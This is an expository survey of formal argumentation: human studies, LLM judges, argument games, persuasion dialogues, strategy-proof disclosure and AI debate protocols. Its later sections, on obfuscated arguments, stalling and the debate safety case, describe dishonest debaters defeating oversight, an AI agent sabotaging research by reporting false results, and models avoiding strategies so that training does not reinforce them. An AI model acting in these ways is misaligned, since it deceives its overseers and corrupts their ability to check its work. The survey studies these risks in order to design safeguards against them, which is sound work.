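If people misjudge arguments because they lose track of the attacks between them, seeing a graph of those attacks should help. Vesic and colleagues tested this with 98 master's students in Belgrade who had never studied argumentation. After a tutorial, the students rated the arguments in 16 tasks on a four-point scale. One group saw only the text, and the other also saw the graph. The researchers asked whether several principles describe human reasoning, but they also scored answers that follow the principles as correct, which treats the principles as a normative standard.

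| Principle | Requirement | Text only | Text and graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independence | Unconnected arguments don't change a ranking | 73.1% | 88.8% |
| Anonymity within tasks | Arguments in matching positions are equally strong | 71.5% | 91.4% |
| Anonymity between tasks | Graphs of the same shape get the same ranking | 24.9% | 63.5% |
| Void precedence | An unattacked argument is stronger than any attacked one | 47.3% | 73.0% |
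| Maximality | An unattacked argument gets the top rating | 38.8% | 57.2% |

The drawing improved compliance with all five principles. The last two make sense only if all arguments start out equally good. In one task, no other argument attacked the claim that the tennis association should give more money to young players, yet few students gave it and the other unattacked argument the top rating. A QBAF with a modest base score for that claim wouldn't give it the top rating either. A weighted semantics can therefore accept ratings that an unweighted one counts as errors.

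A much larger study, *Human Compliance with Normative Principles in Argumentation* (Petrović, Teovanović and colleagues, 2024), found no benefit from showing people the argument graph. It was a preregistered online experiment with 1,048 people, mostly in the UK. Each person saw one set of three arguments, with or without the graph. In the neutral set, A is the claim that it won't rain today, B is the objection that the clouds mean it will, and C is the objection to B that those are cumulus clouds, which don't produce rain. To comply with reinstatement, a participant had to rate C at least as high as A, and A above B.

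Between 10.3% and 16.5% of participants in each group complied with the principle. Someone choosing ratings at random on the five-point scale would comply 16% of the time. But the typical answer wasn't random. In the neutral text-only group, C averaged 4.14, B 3.16 and A 2.30. Petrović and colleagues suggest that A scored badly because it is a claim with no reason attached. Quadratic energy can reproduce that order with base scores of 0.3 for A, 0.7 for B and 0.9 for C, which give final strengths of 0.26, 0.39 and 0.90. The data therefore count against the principle as a description of unweighted judgement, but they don't refute gradual semantics in general. To test those semantics, researchers would have to measure each argument's base score before showing the others.

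The other set concerned whether natural water is healthier than chemically identical water from a laboratory. It was meant to trigger a preference for natural things, and did so to some extent. Participants rated the unattacked chemistry argument about 3.6, compared with 4.1 for the unattacked argument about clouds. Showing the graph did not reduce this effect.

Preparation may explain why the two studies' results differ. The Belgrade students had a tutorial and many tasks, whereas the online participants had no tutorial and spent 100 seconds on average. Later work partly supports this explanation. Teovanović, Vesic and Yun (2026), in *Human compliance with computational argumentation principles*, confirmed that a graph improves compliance with some principles, but not with newly added ones such as reinstatement. A brief tutorial improved compliance with several principles, as did having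 people draw the graph themselves when they had not been given one. A diagram alone is therefore unlikely to be enough for an untrained judge to follow the semantics.

### Language models as judges

In *Can LLMs Judge Debates?*, Sanayei, Vesic and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models rank the arguments in a debate in the same way as QuAD, the predecessor of DF-QuAD. They used 19 short debates from DebatePedia, with about 13 arguments each, and the three acts of the jury play *Twelve Angry Men*, with 39, 33 and 11 arguments. People had already drawn argument graphs for all of them. The models received only the arguments in order, without the graphs' arrows.

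The four main models were GPT-4o, Claude 3 Sonnet, Command R+ and Llama 3 70B, all from 2024 and far weaker than current ones. Sanayei and colleagues measured agreement with Spearman's correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. When simply told to rank the arguments, the models averaged 0.11 on both datasets. With the best prompt, which included three worked examples and asked the model to list the attacks and supports before ranking, they averaged 0.46 on DebatePedia and 0.35 on the play.

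Length and order both affected the correlation. With the best prompt, it was 0.43 on the shortest act of the play but 0.33 and 0.28 on the longer two. With the plain prompt, models did best on the shortest quarter of DebatePedia arguments, at 0.42, and worst on the third quarter, at 0.11. The worked examples with reasoning almost removed this difference. To test order, Sanayei and colleagues rearranged the arguments without changing the graph and gave them to Llama 3 70B. With the best prompt, its correlation fell from 0.45 to 0.34 on DebatePedia and from 0.35 to 0.17 on the play. If a judge's ranking depends on the order of presentation, debaters have a reason to compete over speaking order.

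Part of the difficulty was identifying the relations between arguments. With the best prompt, the models' reconstructed graphs had an F1 of 0.71 on DebatePedia and 0.56 on the play. Prompts that produced better graphs also tended to produce better rankings. The best current model solved most of ArgGYM's problems, where the structure is mostly explicit, but when the graph is known, a solver should compute the verdict anyway.

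It's less clear that a higher correlation would mean better judgement. Sanayei and colleagues treat QuAD as a proxy for human reasoning, citing Vesic and colleagues for evidence that people's judgements align closely with its principles. But participants in that study followed void precedence less than half the time when they saw only text, which is all the models saw. Nobody asked people to rank the debates that the models ranked. Since every argument started with a base score of 0.5, QuAD's scores didn't reflect how convincing each one was, so a model that correctly marked down a weak argument could correlate less well with QuAD.

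### When people and the semantics disagree

When people's judgments don't match the semantics, the semantics may be wrong about argument. People argue all their lives, and a theory that rejects most of their conclusions may have left something out. Or people may reason badly, in which case the semantics could help them. Bezou Vrakatseli and colleagues draw a comparison with probability, where people make many mistakes but hardly anyone concludes that the theory is wrong.

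It is harder to fault people for departing from an argumentation semantics than for departing from probability theory. Probability theory has one set of rules, and anyone can check its predictions against how often things happen. But several argumentation semantics contradict one another, so somebody has to show which is right before calling people's departures from it errors. The arguments given for a semantics are sometimes weak. For the principle that fewer attackers are better, Bezou Vrakatseli and colleagues could find only appeals to experiments and a claim that it is "natural". They think experiments can still show which concepts people find easy to use, and that a normative theory should be stated in those terms.

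Better experiments could separate the two readings. Researchers could ask each participant to draw the attacks between arguments and rate every argument in isolation, then apply the semantics to that person's own graph. Any remaining disagreement would not come from a misread attack or an unrecorded doubt. They could also check whether people move towards the semantics when they think harder. There is a hint of this in the Belgrade data, where students who resisted tempting wrong answers on a separate reasoning test followed the semantics more often (a correlation of 0.34), though only in the group that saw the graph. A shift after a tutorial is weaker evidence, since the tutorial may just teach people what the experimenter wants.

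The most useful test for oversight would have known right answers. Rahwan, Cramer, Vesic, Petrović and their colleagues measured agreement with a semantics or compliance with a principle, not whether participants reached the truth. The treasure island scenario would be easy to adapt into such a test. Suppose 70% of islanders are honest, Hans accuses Irina of being untrustworthy, and Greg then accuses Hans. If dishonest islanders always lie, the probability that Irina is honest falls from 0.70 to 0.50 after the first accusation and returns to 0.70 after the second. A participant who trusts Irina less after both accusations than before them is therefore making a mistake.

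If dishonest islanders instead make accusations at random, half the time, the three probabilities become 0.70, 0.29 and 0.56. People's partial recovery is then correct and restoring full confidence would be a mistake, although the graph is the same. Researchers could tell participants which kind of island they are on and compare how many treasures the participants find with and without the computed verdict.

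## Rules for dialogues between two arguers

The people in those experiments judged arguments that somebody else had assembled, but the parties to a dispute put forward their own, and the rules they follow help determine which arguments come up. Some of these rules are for argument games, in which two players test whether an argument in a finished graph is acceptable. Others are for persuasion dialogues, in which the parties build the graph as they talk.

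### The grounded game

Caminada's *Argumentation Semantics as Formal Discussion* describes the standard game for grounded semantics. The proponent starts with the argument to be tested. The players then take turns, and each move must attack the one before it. Only the opponent may repeat an argument. A player who cannot move loses.

Suppose the loan applicant wants to establish b, that the break was training the employer requested. The applicant plays b, the bank replies with c (the letter is unsigned), and the applicant answers with d (the logged phone call). Nothing attacks d, so the bank has no reply and the applicant wins.

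One win doesn't show that an argument is acceptable, because the opponent may have played badly. Suppose b had another attacker, "The training ended three months before the applicant went back to work", which nobody can answer. If the bank attacked with c instead, it would still lose, even though b is not acceptable. The proponent therefore needs a winning strategy, a plan that has a reply to every attack the opponent could make and always leaves the opponent without a move. In *Proof Theories and Algorithms for Abstract Argumentation Frameworks*, Modgil and Caminada state the theorem that, in a finite graph, an argument is in the grounded extension exactly when its proponent has a winning strategy.

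This holds because the grounded extension is built in rounds. In the loan dispute, d entered in the first round and b in the second. Whenever an argument enters, each of its attackers is already attacked by an argument from an earlier round. The proponent can therefore answer each attack with an argument from an earlier round than its last, never repeating one, until the opponent faces an unattacked argument. If the argument is outside the grounded extension, it has an attacker that no member of the extension attacks. When the opponent plays that attacker, any reply also lies outside the extension, so the opponent can do the same to the reply. The proponent, who may not repeat arguments, eventually runs out of moves.

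A proponent without a winning strategy may be defending either a rejected argument or an undecided one. *The Skeptic’s Argumentation Game*, by Bowers, Xia and Ludäscher, distinguishes the two cases with a game that can end in a draw. If neither player has a winning strategy, the argument is undecided.

Winning strategies can also be too large to read. Caminada gives a family of graphs in which the number of lines of play doubles with every four arguments added. At 80 arguments, a winning strategy has over a million branches. He proposes a different game in which the opponent can concede or retract individual points, so the players never have to settle the same point twice. For the same graph, a proponent who plays well needs 160 moves in total. Winning one game is enough to prove that the argument is in the grounded extension. This format is better for an overseer, who will usually have one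 transcript rather than a complete strategy.

### The preferred game

The proponent may not repeat arguments in the grounded game because an argument in the grounded extension cannot depend on itself for its defence. Preferred semantics allows this dependence, so to test whether an argument is in at least one preferred extension, Modgil and Caminada let the proponent, but not the opponent, repeat arguments. They also require that the proponent's arguments never attack one another.

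The two witnesses show how the grounded and preferred games differ. If the applicant plays p (the course in Leeds), the bank replies with q (the placement in Hull), and only p attacks q. In the grounded game, the applicant cannot repeat p, so the applicant loses. In the preferred game, the applicant can repeat p but the bank cannot repeat q, so the applicant wins. The same thing happens if the applicant starts with s (that the break should not count). The players play s, r, p and q in turn, and the applicant then needs p again.

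The ban on conflicts has to cover the applicant's whole strategy. Suppose a claim faces two objections, one that only the Leeds story answers and one that only the Hull story answers. The applicant could win either line of play by telling the story that answers that objection, but no preferred extension contains both stories, so the claim is not acceptable. A judge who followed only one line would miss the contradiction. Caminada describes a version modelled on Socratic questioning, in which the questioner can expose the contradiction within one conversation by returning to any earlier answer.

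Testing whether an argument is in every preferred extension requires a more complex game. The players exchange whole admissible sets, and the opponent wins by finding one that conflicts with every admissible set containing the argument.

### Dialogues that build the graph

*Argumentation Without Arguments* (2010) calls the proponent and opponent in an argument game "just metaphors" for a computation. Dialogue systems, by contrast, are meant for real parties who disagree, and an argument enters the graph only when one of them makes it.

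The philosophers Walton and Krabbe classify dialogues by their goals. Persuasion aims to resolve a conflict of opinion, while negotiation aims to resolve a conflict of interest. The other types are information seeking, deliberation about what to do, inquiry, and the quarrel, which is a verbal substitute for a fight. A conversation can shift between types. For example, the bank might ask when the break began, argue with the applicant about whether it counts, and finally offer a smaller loan. Prakken suggests in *Models of Persuasion Dialogue* that persuasion differs from information seeking, deliberation and inquiry mainly in that it is a zero-sum game when there are two parties. This matters for oversight because withholding a relevant fact spoils an inquiry but may be a good strategy in a persuasion dialogue.

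*Coherence and Flexibility in Dialogue Games for Argumentation* (Prakken, 2005) sets out a family of persuasion systems with five kinds of moves. Each move after the first replies to an earlier move by the other party, and either attacks it or surrenders to it.

| Move | Attacking replies | Surrendering replies |
|---|---|---|
| Claim a statement | Ask why | Concede the statement |
| Ask why | Give an argument for the statement | Retract the statement |
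| Give an argument | Ask why a premise holds, or give an argument that defeats it | Concede a premise or the conclusion |
| Concede | None | None |
| Retract | None | None |

The system determines who is ahead at every point in the dialogue. A move is "in" if the other party has surrendered to it or if all attacking replies to it are "out"; otherwise it is out. The proponent is ahead when the first move is in. In the loan dispute, the applicant claims that the break should not count and is ahead until the bank asks why. The applicant regains the lead by citing the employer's letter, loses it when the bank objects that the letter is unsigned, and regains it by mentioning the phone call.

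The moves also change each party's commitments, the statements it has publicly adopted and can be expected to defend. Claiming or conceding a statement adds it to the speaker's commitments, and giving an argument adds its premises and conclusion. Retracting a statement removes it, while asking why a statement holds changes no commitments. Commitments need not match beliefs, as in Prakken's example of a suspect who pleads innocent while knowing they are guilty.

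Prakken shows that requiring each party's commitments to be consistent can block a good argument. Suppose the applicant first says that the break was a course in Leeds and, when asked for proof, relies on the employer's letter instead. The bank then argues that the applicant was not in Leeds and so was not being paid. A good reply would be that the employer paid staff wherever they trained, so even an absence from Leeds would not show that the pay had stopped. If the system counts the absence as a premise of this reply, the reply contradicts the applicant's earlier commitment and the rule forbids it. If the system also allows only moves that could affect who is winning, the applicant may not be able to retract the statement about Leeds.

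### Turns, relevance and stopping

Prakken's most liberal protocol lets the parties reply to any earlier move and keep talking until the other interrupts. This can produce rambling dialogues, so he also defines a stricter protocol in which every attack must be relevant, meaning it changes who is winning. Suppose the applicant has given up on the letter and now relies on payroll records. Another objection to the letter would not change the status of the main claim, so the bank may not make it. The turn passes as soon as the speaker takes the lead, so each turn consists of any number of surrenders followed by at most one attack.

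A weaker version of the relevance rule allows several attacks in one turn, which suits parliamentary debates and other exchanges where the parties cannot answer each other immediately. Allowing only one reply to each move, by contrast, keeps a dialogue short but can be unfair, since a party that later thinks of a better objection cannot go back and make it. None of these rules depends on an argument's content, so, as Prakken points out, an argument that someone owes money because the earth is round could count as structurally relevant.

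Philosophers usually define a persuasion dialogue as ending when the opponent concedes the main claim or the proponent retracts it. Neither party can normally force this, because the other can look for new evidence or challenge every premise of every new argument. Prakken concludes that theorems about termination have limited practical value and that most real dialogues end because the parties, or someone else, decide to stop. His rule for determining who is currently winning gives a result whenever that happens.

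Under the strict relevance rule, it is always the losing party's turn, so whoever is due to speak when time runs out loses. The bank could therefore take the lead in the last seconds by simply asking why a premise holds. An overseer who sets a time limit should ban new challenges near the end. Another option is to let a third party decide, as in Prakken's *A Formal Model of Adjudication Dialogues*, which adds a neutral adjudicator. Legal procedures work this way, since a court can convict a suspect who maintains their innocence throughout.

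### Soundness and fairness

The current winner is useful to an overseer only if the result agrees with the underlying logic. Roughly, a protocol is sound if, whenever the proponent is winning, the statements that the parties have made and adequately defended yield an acceptable argument for the main claim. It is fair if the converse holds, so that a proponent whose claim follows from those statements is winning. Prakken proves both properties under grounded semantics for finite dialogues without surrenders. (A party that surrenders can give away a winning position.)

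The proof also assumes that the parties have made every relevant counterargument that the stated premises allow. Suppose the applicant says that the employer asked for the training in March. The bank objects that the letter is unsigned, and the applicant replies that the employer confirmed the request by phone and gave the applicant's starting date as April. The applicant's own statements now suggest that there was no employer in March who could have asked for the training. If the bank doesn't notice, the applicant is winning even though the stated information doesn't support the claim. Modgil calls the required standard "logically perfect" play in *Dialogical Scaffolding for Human and Artificial Agent Reasoning*. People won't reliably meet it, but if somebody translated the recorded premises into a formal language, a program could search them for missed counterarguments.

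Neither guarantee covers evidence that one party knows about and never mentions.

### The withheld phone call

Suppose the only record of the employer's call is in the bank's log, and the applicant does not know about the record. Since the refusal stands without d, the bank can win by not disclosing the record. It can do so without saying anything false, even under a sound and fair protocol.

Requiring honesty would not solve this. Prakken's survey describes a system by Parsons, Wooldridge and Amgoud in which agents may assert only what they can support with an argument. Someone who sees only the dialogue cannot check whether an agent has such an argument, because that depends on the agent's private beliefs. The rule also restricts only what agents assert, so it does not apply to a bank that never mentions the call.

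Rahwan and Larson (2008), in *Mechanism Design for Abstract Argumentation*, asked when self-interest would lead the parties to disclose all their arguments. Mechanism design is the branch of game theory that looks for rules under which self-interested people produce the outcome the designer wants. In this model, all parties submit their arguments at the same time, and a program computes the grounded extension of the combined graph. The parties can hide arguments but cannot invent them. The procedure is strategy-proof if no party can do better by hiding arguments, whatever the others submit.

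Rahwan and Larson identified exactly which graphs make the procedure strategy-proof when each party wants as many of its own arguments accepted as possible. The loan dispute would not meet their condition. If the bank holds a, c and d, it gets only d accepted by submitting all three, but gets both a and c accepted by hiding d.

A party usually cares about one conclusion, and the bank cares about a. In *A Characterisation of Strategy-Proofness for Grounded Argumentation Semantics*, Rahwan, Larson and Tohmé give each party a single focal argument that it wants accepted. Their first example is a chain of four arguments like the one in the loan dispute. The party that holds both ends of the chain wins only by hiding the argument at the start, which corresponds to d.

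They prove that the procedure is strategy-proof exactly when hiding arguments never turns a loss into a win. Let $A_i$ be the arguments of party $i$, $\hat a_i$ its focal argument, $A_{-i}$ the arguments the others submit, and $GE(X)$ the grounded extension of the graph restricted to $X$. For every party $i$, every $S \subseteq A_i$ and every possible $A_{-i}$, the condition is

$$\hat a_i \notin GE(A_i \cup A_{-i}) \;\Rightarrow\; \hat a_i \notin GE((A_i \setminus S) \cup A_{-i}).$$

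This is close to a restatement of the goal, and Rahwan and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to apply, so they add a simpler sufficient condition. Disclosing everything is always a best strategy if no party holds an argument that attacks its own focal argument, directly or indirectly. An indirect attack is a path with an odd number of arrows. The path from d to a has three arrows, so the bank does not meet the condition.

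The condition is not necessary. If the bank also had an unanswerable objection to b, the refusal would stand with or without the phone call, so the bank would lose nothing by disclosing the call. Pan, Larson and Rahwan study the same question under preferred semantics in *Argumentation Mechanism Design for Preferred Semantics*.

The sufficient condition is of limited use as a safeguard because it guarantees disclosure only by parties that hold nothing that could help the other side, and an overseer has the least reason to worry about those parties. Rahwan and colleagues describe a party that fails the condition in their example as contradicting itself. That seems too harsh for a bank that merely has a record of a phone call, since any institution that keeps thorough records will probably hold some evidence against its own decisions.

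### How hard it is to choose what to hide

Choosing which arguments to disclose can be computationally hard. Suppose a party knows all the other arguments and asks whether disclosing some of its own would get its focal argument accepted. Under grounded semantics, this question is NP-complete. It is in NP because a program can quickly check any proposed selection.

The problem is as hard as any in NP because satisfiability, the standard NP-complete problem, can be reduced to it. Satisfiability asks whether the variables in a logical formula can be set so that every clause has at least one variable with the value the clause specifies for it. In the reduction, the party has one unattacked argument for each variable, and disclosing it makes the variable true. This argument attacks another, already in the graph, that represents the variable being false. Each clause becomes an objection to the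 focal argument, and the arguments for the values that would satisfy the clause attack this objection. The focal argument is then accepted exactly when the party's choices satisfy every clause.

This gives an overseer little protection. The bank has three arguments, so it has only eight possible submissions. With 20 arguments it would have about a million, and a computer could still try them all. The bank's main difficulty is that it may not know what evidence the applicant has. If the applicant also has a record of the call, hiding d gains the bank nothing and may make it look dishonest.

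### An opponent with the same knowledge

If both parties know all the arguments, withholding some of them no longer works against a competent opponent. The party that would win on the full graph can submit every argument, which makes the combined graph complete whatever the other party leaves out. In the loan dispute, an applicant who knows about the call will mention it, and the refusal fails.

Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, use the same reasoning in a simple model of AI debate. Both debaters see all the facts, and each reveals one fact per round to a judge who updates correctly on it. If the right answer depends on at most $N$ facts, $N$ rounds are enough for either debater to reveal them all without the other's help. With fewer rounds, the guarantee no longer holds, even though both debaters know all the facts. Kovařík and Carey leave debaters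 with incomplete or differing information as an extension of the model.

Two copies of the same AI model differ much less in what they know than a bank and a loan applicant do. In the loan dispute, the obvious remedy is to give the applicant the bank's file, including the call log, before the argument begins. This would not reveal anything that both sides have missed, such as a call from a number that does not belong to the employer. Someone independent would also have to check that the file is complete, because a bank that would hide the call during the dispute has the same reason to leave it out of the file.

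## What AI debate guarantees and what argument games guarantee

A winning strategy in an argument game proves that an argument is acceptable in a particular graph. Theorems about AI debate are meant to show that the judge reaches the correct answer to a question the judge could not have answered alone. These theorems require assumptions about the debaters, the question and the judge. Most of the theoretical work since 2018 has gone into making the assumptions about the debaters more realistic.

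### What all-powerful debaters can settle

The original 2018 debate game depends on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie, a conjecture about people and AI systems. To see what the game could achieve if this conjecture were true, Irving and colleagues replace the human judge with a polynomial-time algorithm and give the debaters unlimited computing power.

A judge who hears no statements can settle the questions in P. If one debater, Alice, may propose a solution for the judge to check, the judge can settle the questions in NP. If her opponent Bob may reply, the question becomes whether Alice can say something that Bob cannot answer, which is one level harder. With a polynomial number of turns, Alice wins exactly when

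$$\exists x_0\, \forall x_1\, \exists x_2 \cdots H(q, x_0, x_1, x_2, \ldots)$$

is true, where $q$ is the question, the $x_i$ are the statements and $H$ is the judge's verdict. Perfect play then settles every question in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

Counting primes shows how this works. Suppose Alice says there are 78,499 primes below a million, when there are 78,498. She must also say how many lie below 500,000, and whatever number she gives, her count for at least one half is wrong. Bob names that half, Alice splits it again, and after about 20 rounds they disagree only about whether a single number is prime, which the judge can test. Irving and colleagues present the PSPACE result only as an analogy and do not expect trained models to solve every problem in PSPACE.

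The judge does not even need to read the whole debate. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) count the bits of the question and transcript that a judge must inspect. Suppose a circuit of $s$ logic gates computes the answer. Alice writes down the output of every gate, Bob points to one he claims is wrong, and the judge reads Bob's pointer, that gate's output and its two inputs. This takes $\log_2 s + 3$ bits, or 23 for a circuit with a million gates. More generally, debate can efficiently settle exactly those questions of length $n$ for which a judge needs to read only $O(\log n)$ bits. The result again assumes all-powerful debaters, and the count does not measure how hard each bit is to judge.

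### Flaws that neither side can find

Real debaters have limited computing power, and a dishonest one can exploit this. Suppose Alice claims that a large number $x$ is prime when it is the product of two large primes. Both debaters can quickly test whether $x$ is prime and find that it isn't, but nobody knows a fast way to find its factors on an ordinary computer. Alice divides the numbers between 1 and $x$ into ranges and claims that none of the ranges contains a factor. Bob has to choose a false claim to dispute, then a false part of that claim, and so on. Unless he can factor $x$, he will almost certainly end up disputing something true.

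In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) take this example from a 2020 post by Beth Barnes. The example illustrates the obfuscated arguments problem, in which a dishonest debater produces, with little effort, an argument that both sides know is flawed, although neither can locate the flaw. They note that such arguments also arose naturally in Barnes's experiments.

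In formal argumentation, Bob could also rebut the conclusion directly by presenting the test result, without saying which range contains a factor. If the judge treats that result as beyond dispute, ASPIC+ accepts that $x$ is not prime and, under grounded semantics, leaves the claim about each range undecided. This works because the judge can repeat the test. It would not help if Bob had only a well-founded suspicion that he could not put into an argument.

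### Writing out the whole argument

Another remedy is to make Alice write out her entire argument, in steps that a human could check. In the protocols of *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2024), Bob points to one step and the judge checks only that step. The theorem covers any question that an algorithm can answer in $T$ steps, some of which may consult human judgement. The honest debater needs time of order $T \log T$, which is not much longer than it takes to answer the question, and the number of human judgements does not grow with $T$. This holds even against a dishonest debater with unlimited computing power.

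The theorem has demanding assumptions. The debaters must be able to predict what a human would say about any step, and a human must be able, in principle, to check the full argument. The judge must also be able to question separate copies of the debaters that cannot communicate. This questioning is called cross-examination, and without it the judge's workload grows with the amount of memory the algorithm uses.

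A further theorem covers cases where human judges disagree. In its example, a researcher asks whether caffeine improves learning in college students, and Alice does a meta-analysis. She estimates a 3/4 probability that a human rater would find a clear methodological flaw in one study. If Bob disputes this estimate, raters examine the study, and Alice wins if the share who see the flaw is close enough to 3/4. The honest side wins with a probability of at least 3/5, and repeating the debate can raise that probability.

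The number of judgements is of order $K^2$, where $K$ limits how much small errors in individual judgements can change the final answer. $K$ is small for an average over many people's answers, but large for whether an odd or even number of them said yes, because changing one answer reverses the result. For a fixed $K$, the number of judgements is constant but can still be large. With the constants printed in the paper, settling one disputed step takes about 20 million sampled judgements even when $K = 1$. The machine-checked version of the proof uses different constants.

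### Prover-estimator debate

Writing everything out gives up debate's main advantage, that the debaters can focus on one part of a large argument. Prover-estimator debate keeps this advantage but no longer requires Bob to find the flaw. Alice, the prover, breaks a claim into $q$ subclaims, and Bob, the estimator, assigns each a probability. Alice then chooses a subclaim for further debate and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high, too low or about right. She earns reward if the next round shows an error in the direction she named. In the last round, human judgement replaces Bob's probabilities.

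In the prime number example, Bob can say that $x$ almost certainly has a factor and that each of the $q$ ranges has a $1/q$ chance of containing it. Alice does not know where the factor is either, so she cannot reliably identify a mistake in his estimates.

The guarantee for an honest Alice depends on stability. Let $z$ be the correct answers to the subclaims, $z'$ a randomly corrupted version of them, and $M(z)$ the answer to the original claim that follows from $z$. The decomposition is $\rho$-stable if, whenever each subclaim's answer is wrong with a probability of at most $\epsilon$,

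$$\Pr[M(z') \ne M(z)] \le \rho\,\epsilon.$$

Alice must also be able to answer every subclaim correctly. If both conditions hold for most questions, she can get a positive expected payoff on most of them, whatever Bob does. If the decomposition is unstable, even a truthful Alice can lose. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this as erring on the side of safety, because the protocol cannot then distinguish true arguments from false ones.

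For each strategy a dishonest Alice might adopt, Bob has one that keeps her average payoff low. At equilibrium, Alice therefore answers more than a fraction $1 - 5\epsilon$ of the questions correctly, where $\epsilon$ is small and depends on how reliably the assumptions hold. However, Bob's strategy depends on Alice's, and the protection holds only on average over questions. The bound on Bob's computation also contains the factor $2^{3q}$, which is about a billion for $q = 10$ subclaims.

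The preprint originally defined stability using conditional probabilities, and its main theorem was wrong. Chen, Li and Xun found and fixed the error, and the July 2026 revision uses the definition above.

### Honesty as a dominant strategy

The same three researchers and Brown-Cohen published a simpler protocol in October 2026. In Li and colleagues' protocol, Alice breaks a claim into subclaims and states an answer to each. Bob then computes how sensitive her argument is to errors in those answers. If the sensitivity exceeds an agreed limit $\rho$, Alice loses at once. Otherwise, Bob picks a subclaim at random, using probabilities from the same calculation, and the debate continues on it. After $d$ levels, a human judges the last subclaim.

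Suppose Alice claims that most of the 99 papers on a topic support a statistical assumption, and says that 66 do. If she is wrong about the majority, she must be wrong about at least 17 of the 66. Bob therefore has a better than one in four chance of finding a false subclaim by picking one at random. If she says that only 50 papers support the assumption, a single error could overturn the majority. The sensitivity is then 50, so she loses if the limit is 4.

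If Alice's original answer is wrong, then whatever she does,

$$\Pr[\text{Alice loses}] \ge \rho^{-d}.$$

With $\rho = 4$ and $d = 3$, one run may catch a lie only 1 time in 64, but 293 runs catch it with 99% probability. With 99 subclaims at each level, checking everything would mean judging 970,299 final claims.

Honesty is a dominant strategy here, meaning it is each debater's best choice whatever the other does. The guarantee also holds for each question separately. Li and colleagues expect this to make training more stable than with prover-estimator debate. They also prove that no protocol can do fundamentally better for such decompositions if its only information about human judgement comes from asking questions.

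However, the protocol requires everyone to agree in advance on the rule for combining subclaims, and Alice must be able to answer all of them. If a conclusion needs every one of its $q$ subclaims, as in many mathematical proofs, its sensitivity is $q$, so the protocol saves no work over checking them all.

The judge must also be right about the final subclaim. If the judge errs independently in 1% of final checks, an honest Alice would win all 293 runs only about 5% of the time. An overseer could instead measure how often Alice loses, since a liar would lose at least 2.5% of runs and an honest Alice 1%, but telling those rates apart reliably would take more runs.

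### When optimal play favours the truth

Kovařík and Carey ask which questions suit debate in the first place. They call a debate truth-promoting if every optimal way of playing it leads to the correct answer. In their simple model, a world is a list of features $w_1, w_2, \ldots$ and a question asks for the value of a function $f$ of them. The debaters give answers $a_1$ and $a_2$ and then reveal $N$ features each. The judge ends with an estimate $\hat f$, and the first debater receives

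$$|\hat f - a_2| - |\hat f - a_1|,$$

while the second receives the negative of this. While $N$ rounds are enough when $f$ depends on at most $N$ features, a single extra feature can make the error as large as the scale allows.

Suppose a bank asks whether all twelve of an applicant's payslips are genuine, when each independently has a 50% chance of being genuine. In this case all twelve are, and each debater may show the judge six documents. The honest debater shows six payslips and the opponent shows irrelevant papers. The judge hasn't seen the other six payslips, and so puts the probability that all twelve are genuine at 1 in 64.

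Some questions also leave the judge uncertain until the end. If the bank asks whether the number of genuine payslips is odd, the judge's estimate stays at one half until the last payslip appears. A dishonest debater can stall by raising apparent problems that take several replies to explain away, until the judge runs out of patience.

Kovařík and Carey suggest checking how much the result changes when the debaters swap speaking order. In their model, the largest possible error is at least half the gap between the judge's final estimates under the two orders. A large gap therefore means the error could be large, but a small gap does not prove that the debate found the truth.

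Debates work better when the pieces of evidence are independent given the correct answer. The judge can then add up their log-odds weights, and speaking order no longer matters. Each debater's best strategy is to use the strongest evidence for its side. If both present their evidence in order of strength, the judge can stop once the losing side's remaining arguments could not change the result. These results assume that the judge knows how likely each world is and updates correctly, and that debaters gain nothing by misreporting a feature because the judge could catch and penalise them.

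### A judge the debaters do not know

In these models, the debaters know, or can predict, how the judge will decide. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) assumes only that the judge belongs to a known class of possible judges. In each of many rounds, the debaters receive a question, propose an answer, debate it and hear a verdict, but they never learn the correct answer. For each class of judges, the paper defines a debate learning dimension, which is the number of wrong answers that the best pair of cooperating, deterministic debaters would give on the worst sequence of questions and verdicts. If the dimension is infinite, no such pair can guarantee a limit on its wrong answers.

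Debaters can make far fewer mistakes when they cooperate. In one constructed example, the correct answer to every question except one is the same for all possible judges, but the arguments that persuade the judge vary unpredictably. Cooperating debaters make at most one mistake, while opposed debaters who each follow a strategy optimal in the worst case can be wrong half the time. Lechner and colleagues conclude that training debaters to cooperate deserves more study. But their cooperating debaters want to give correct answers, and an overseer cannot simply reward correctness because it can observe only the judge's verdicts.

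The results on judging errors are more troubling. In ordinary online learning, $k$ false labels add roughly $k$ mistakes, plus a term that grows more slowly. In debate, for some classes of judges with dimension $d$, they force a number of mistakes proportional to $kd$. A randomised method for cooperating debaters limits the expected number of mistakes to $16kd$. The theorems describe specially constructed cases, so they don't show that this many mistakes are typical.

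### A safety case built on debate

Even a perfect protocol would not show that an AI system is safe to use. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, set out what else a developer would have to establish. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. In theirs, an AI agent does AI research for its developer in an offline data centre, and the danger is that it sabotages the work, for example by reporting false results. The argument has four parts:

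- **Training has taught the agent to play the debate game well.** Models might avoid trying certain winning strategies so that training does not reinforce them. Nobody yet has a reliable way to rule this out.
- **Playing well means giving mostly correct answers.** This requires a protocol that defeats obfuscated arguments, stable decompositions, and judges without large systematic errors.
- **The agent stays honest in use.** The developer continues debate training on the agent's actual work.
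- **The setting can tolerate the remaining errors.** A few bad outputs must not be enough to cause serious harm.

Buhl and colleagues do not think that anyone can yet make this argument convincingly. They relied on prover-estimator debate before it was published, and its first version turned out to contain the error in the main theorem. The October 2026 protocol offers firmer support for the second part, but it still needs stable decompositions and reliable judges. Buhl and colleagues expect random judging errors to cancel out during training, but Lechner and colleagues construct a case in which they do not. With a faultless judge, cooperating debaters can expect fewer than nine mistakes no matter how long they continue, but if an average of $k$ verdicts are wrong at random, every strategy averages at least $1.5k$ mistakes.

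Debate may be least useful for knowledge that people cannot break into checkable claims, even when that knowledge is sound. For example, researchers may know from long experience that a project is promising without being able to break that judgement into claims others can check.

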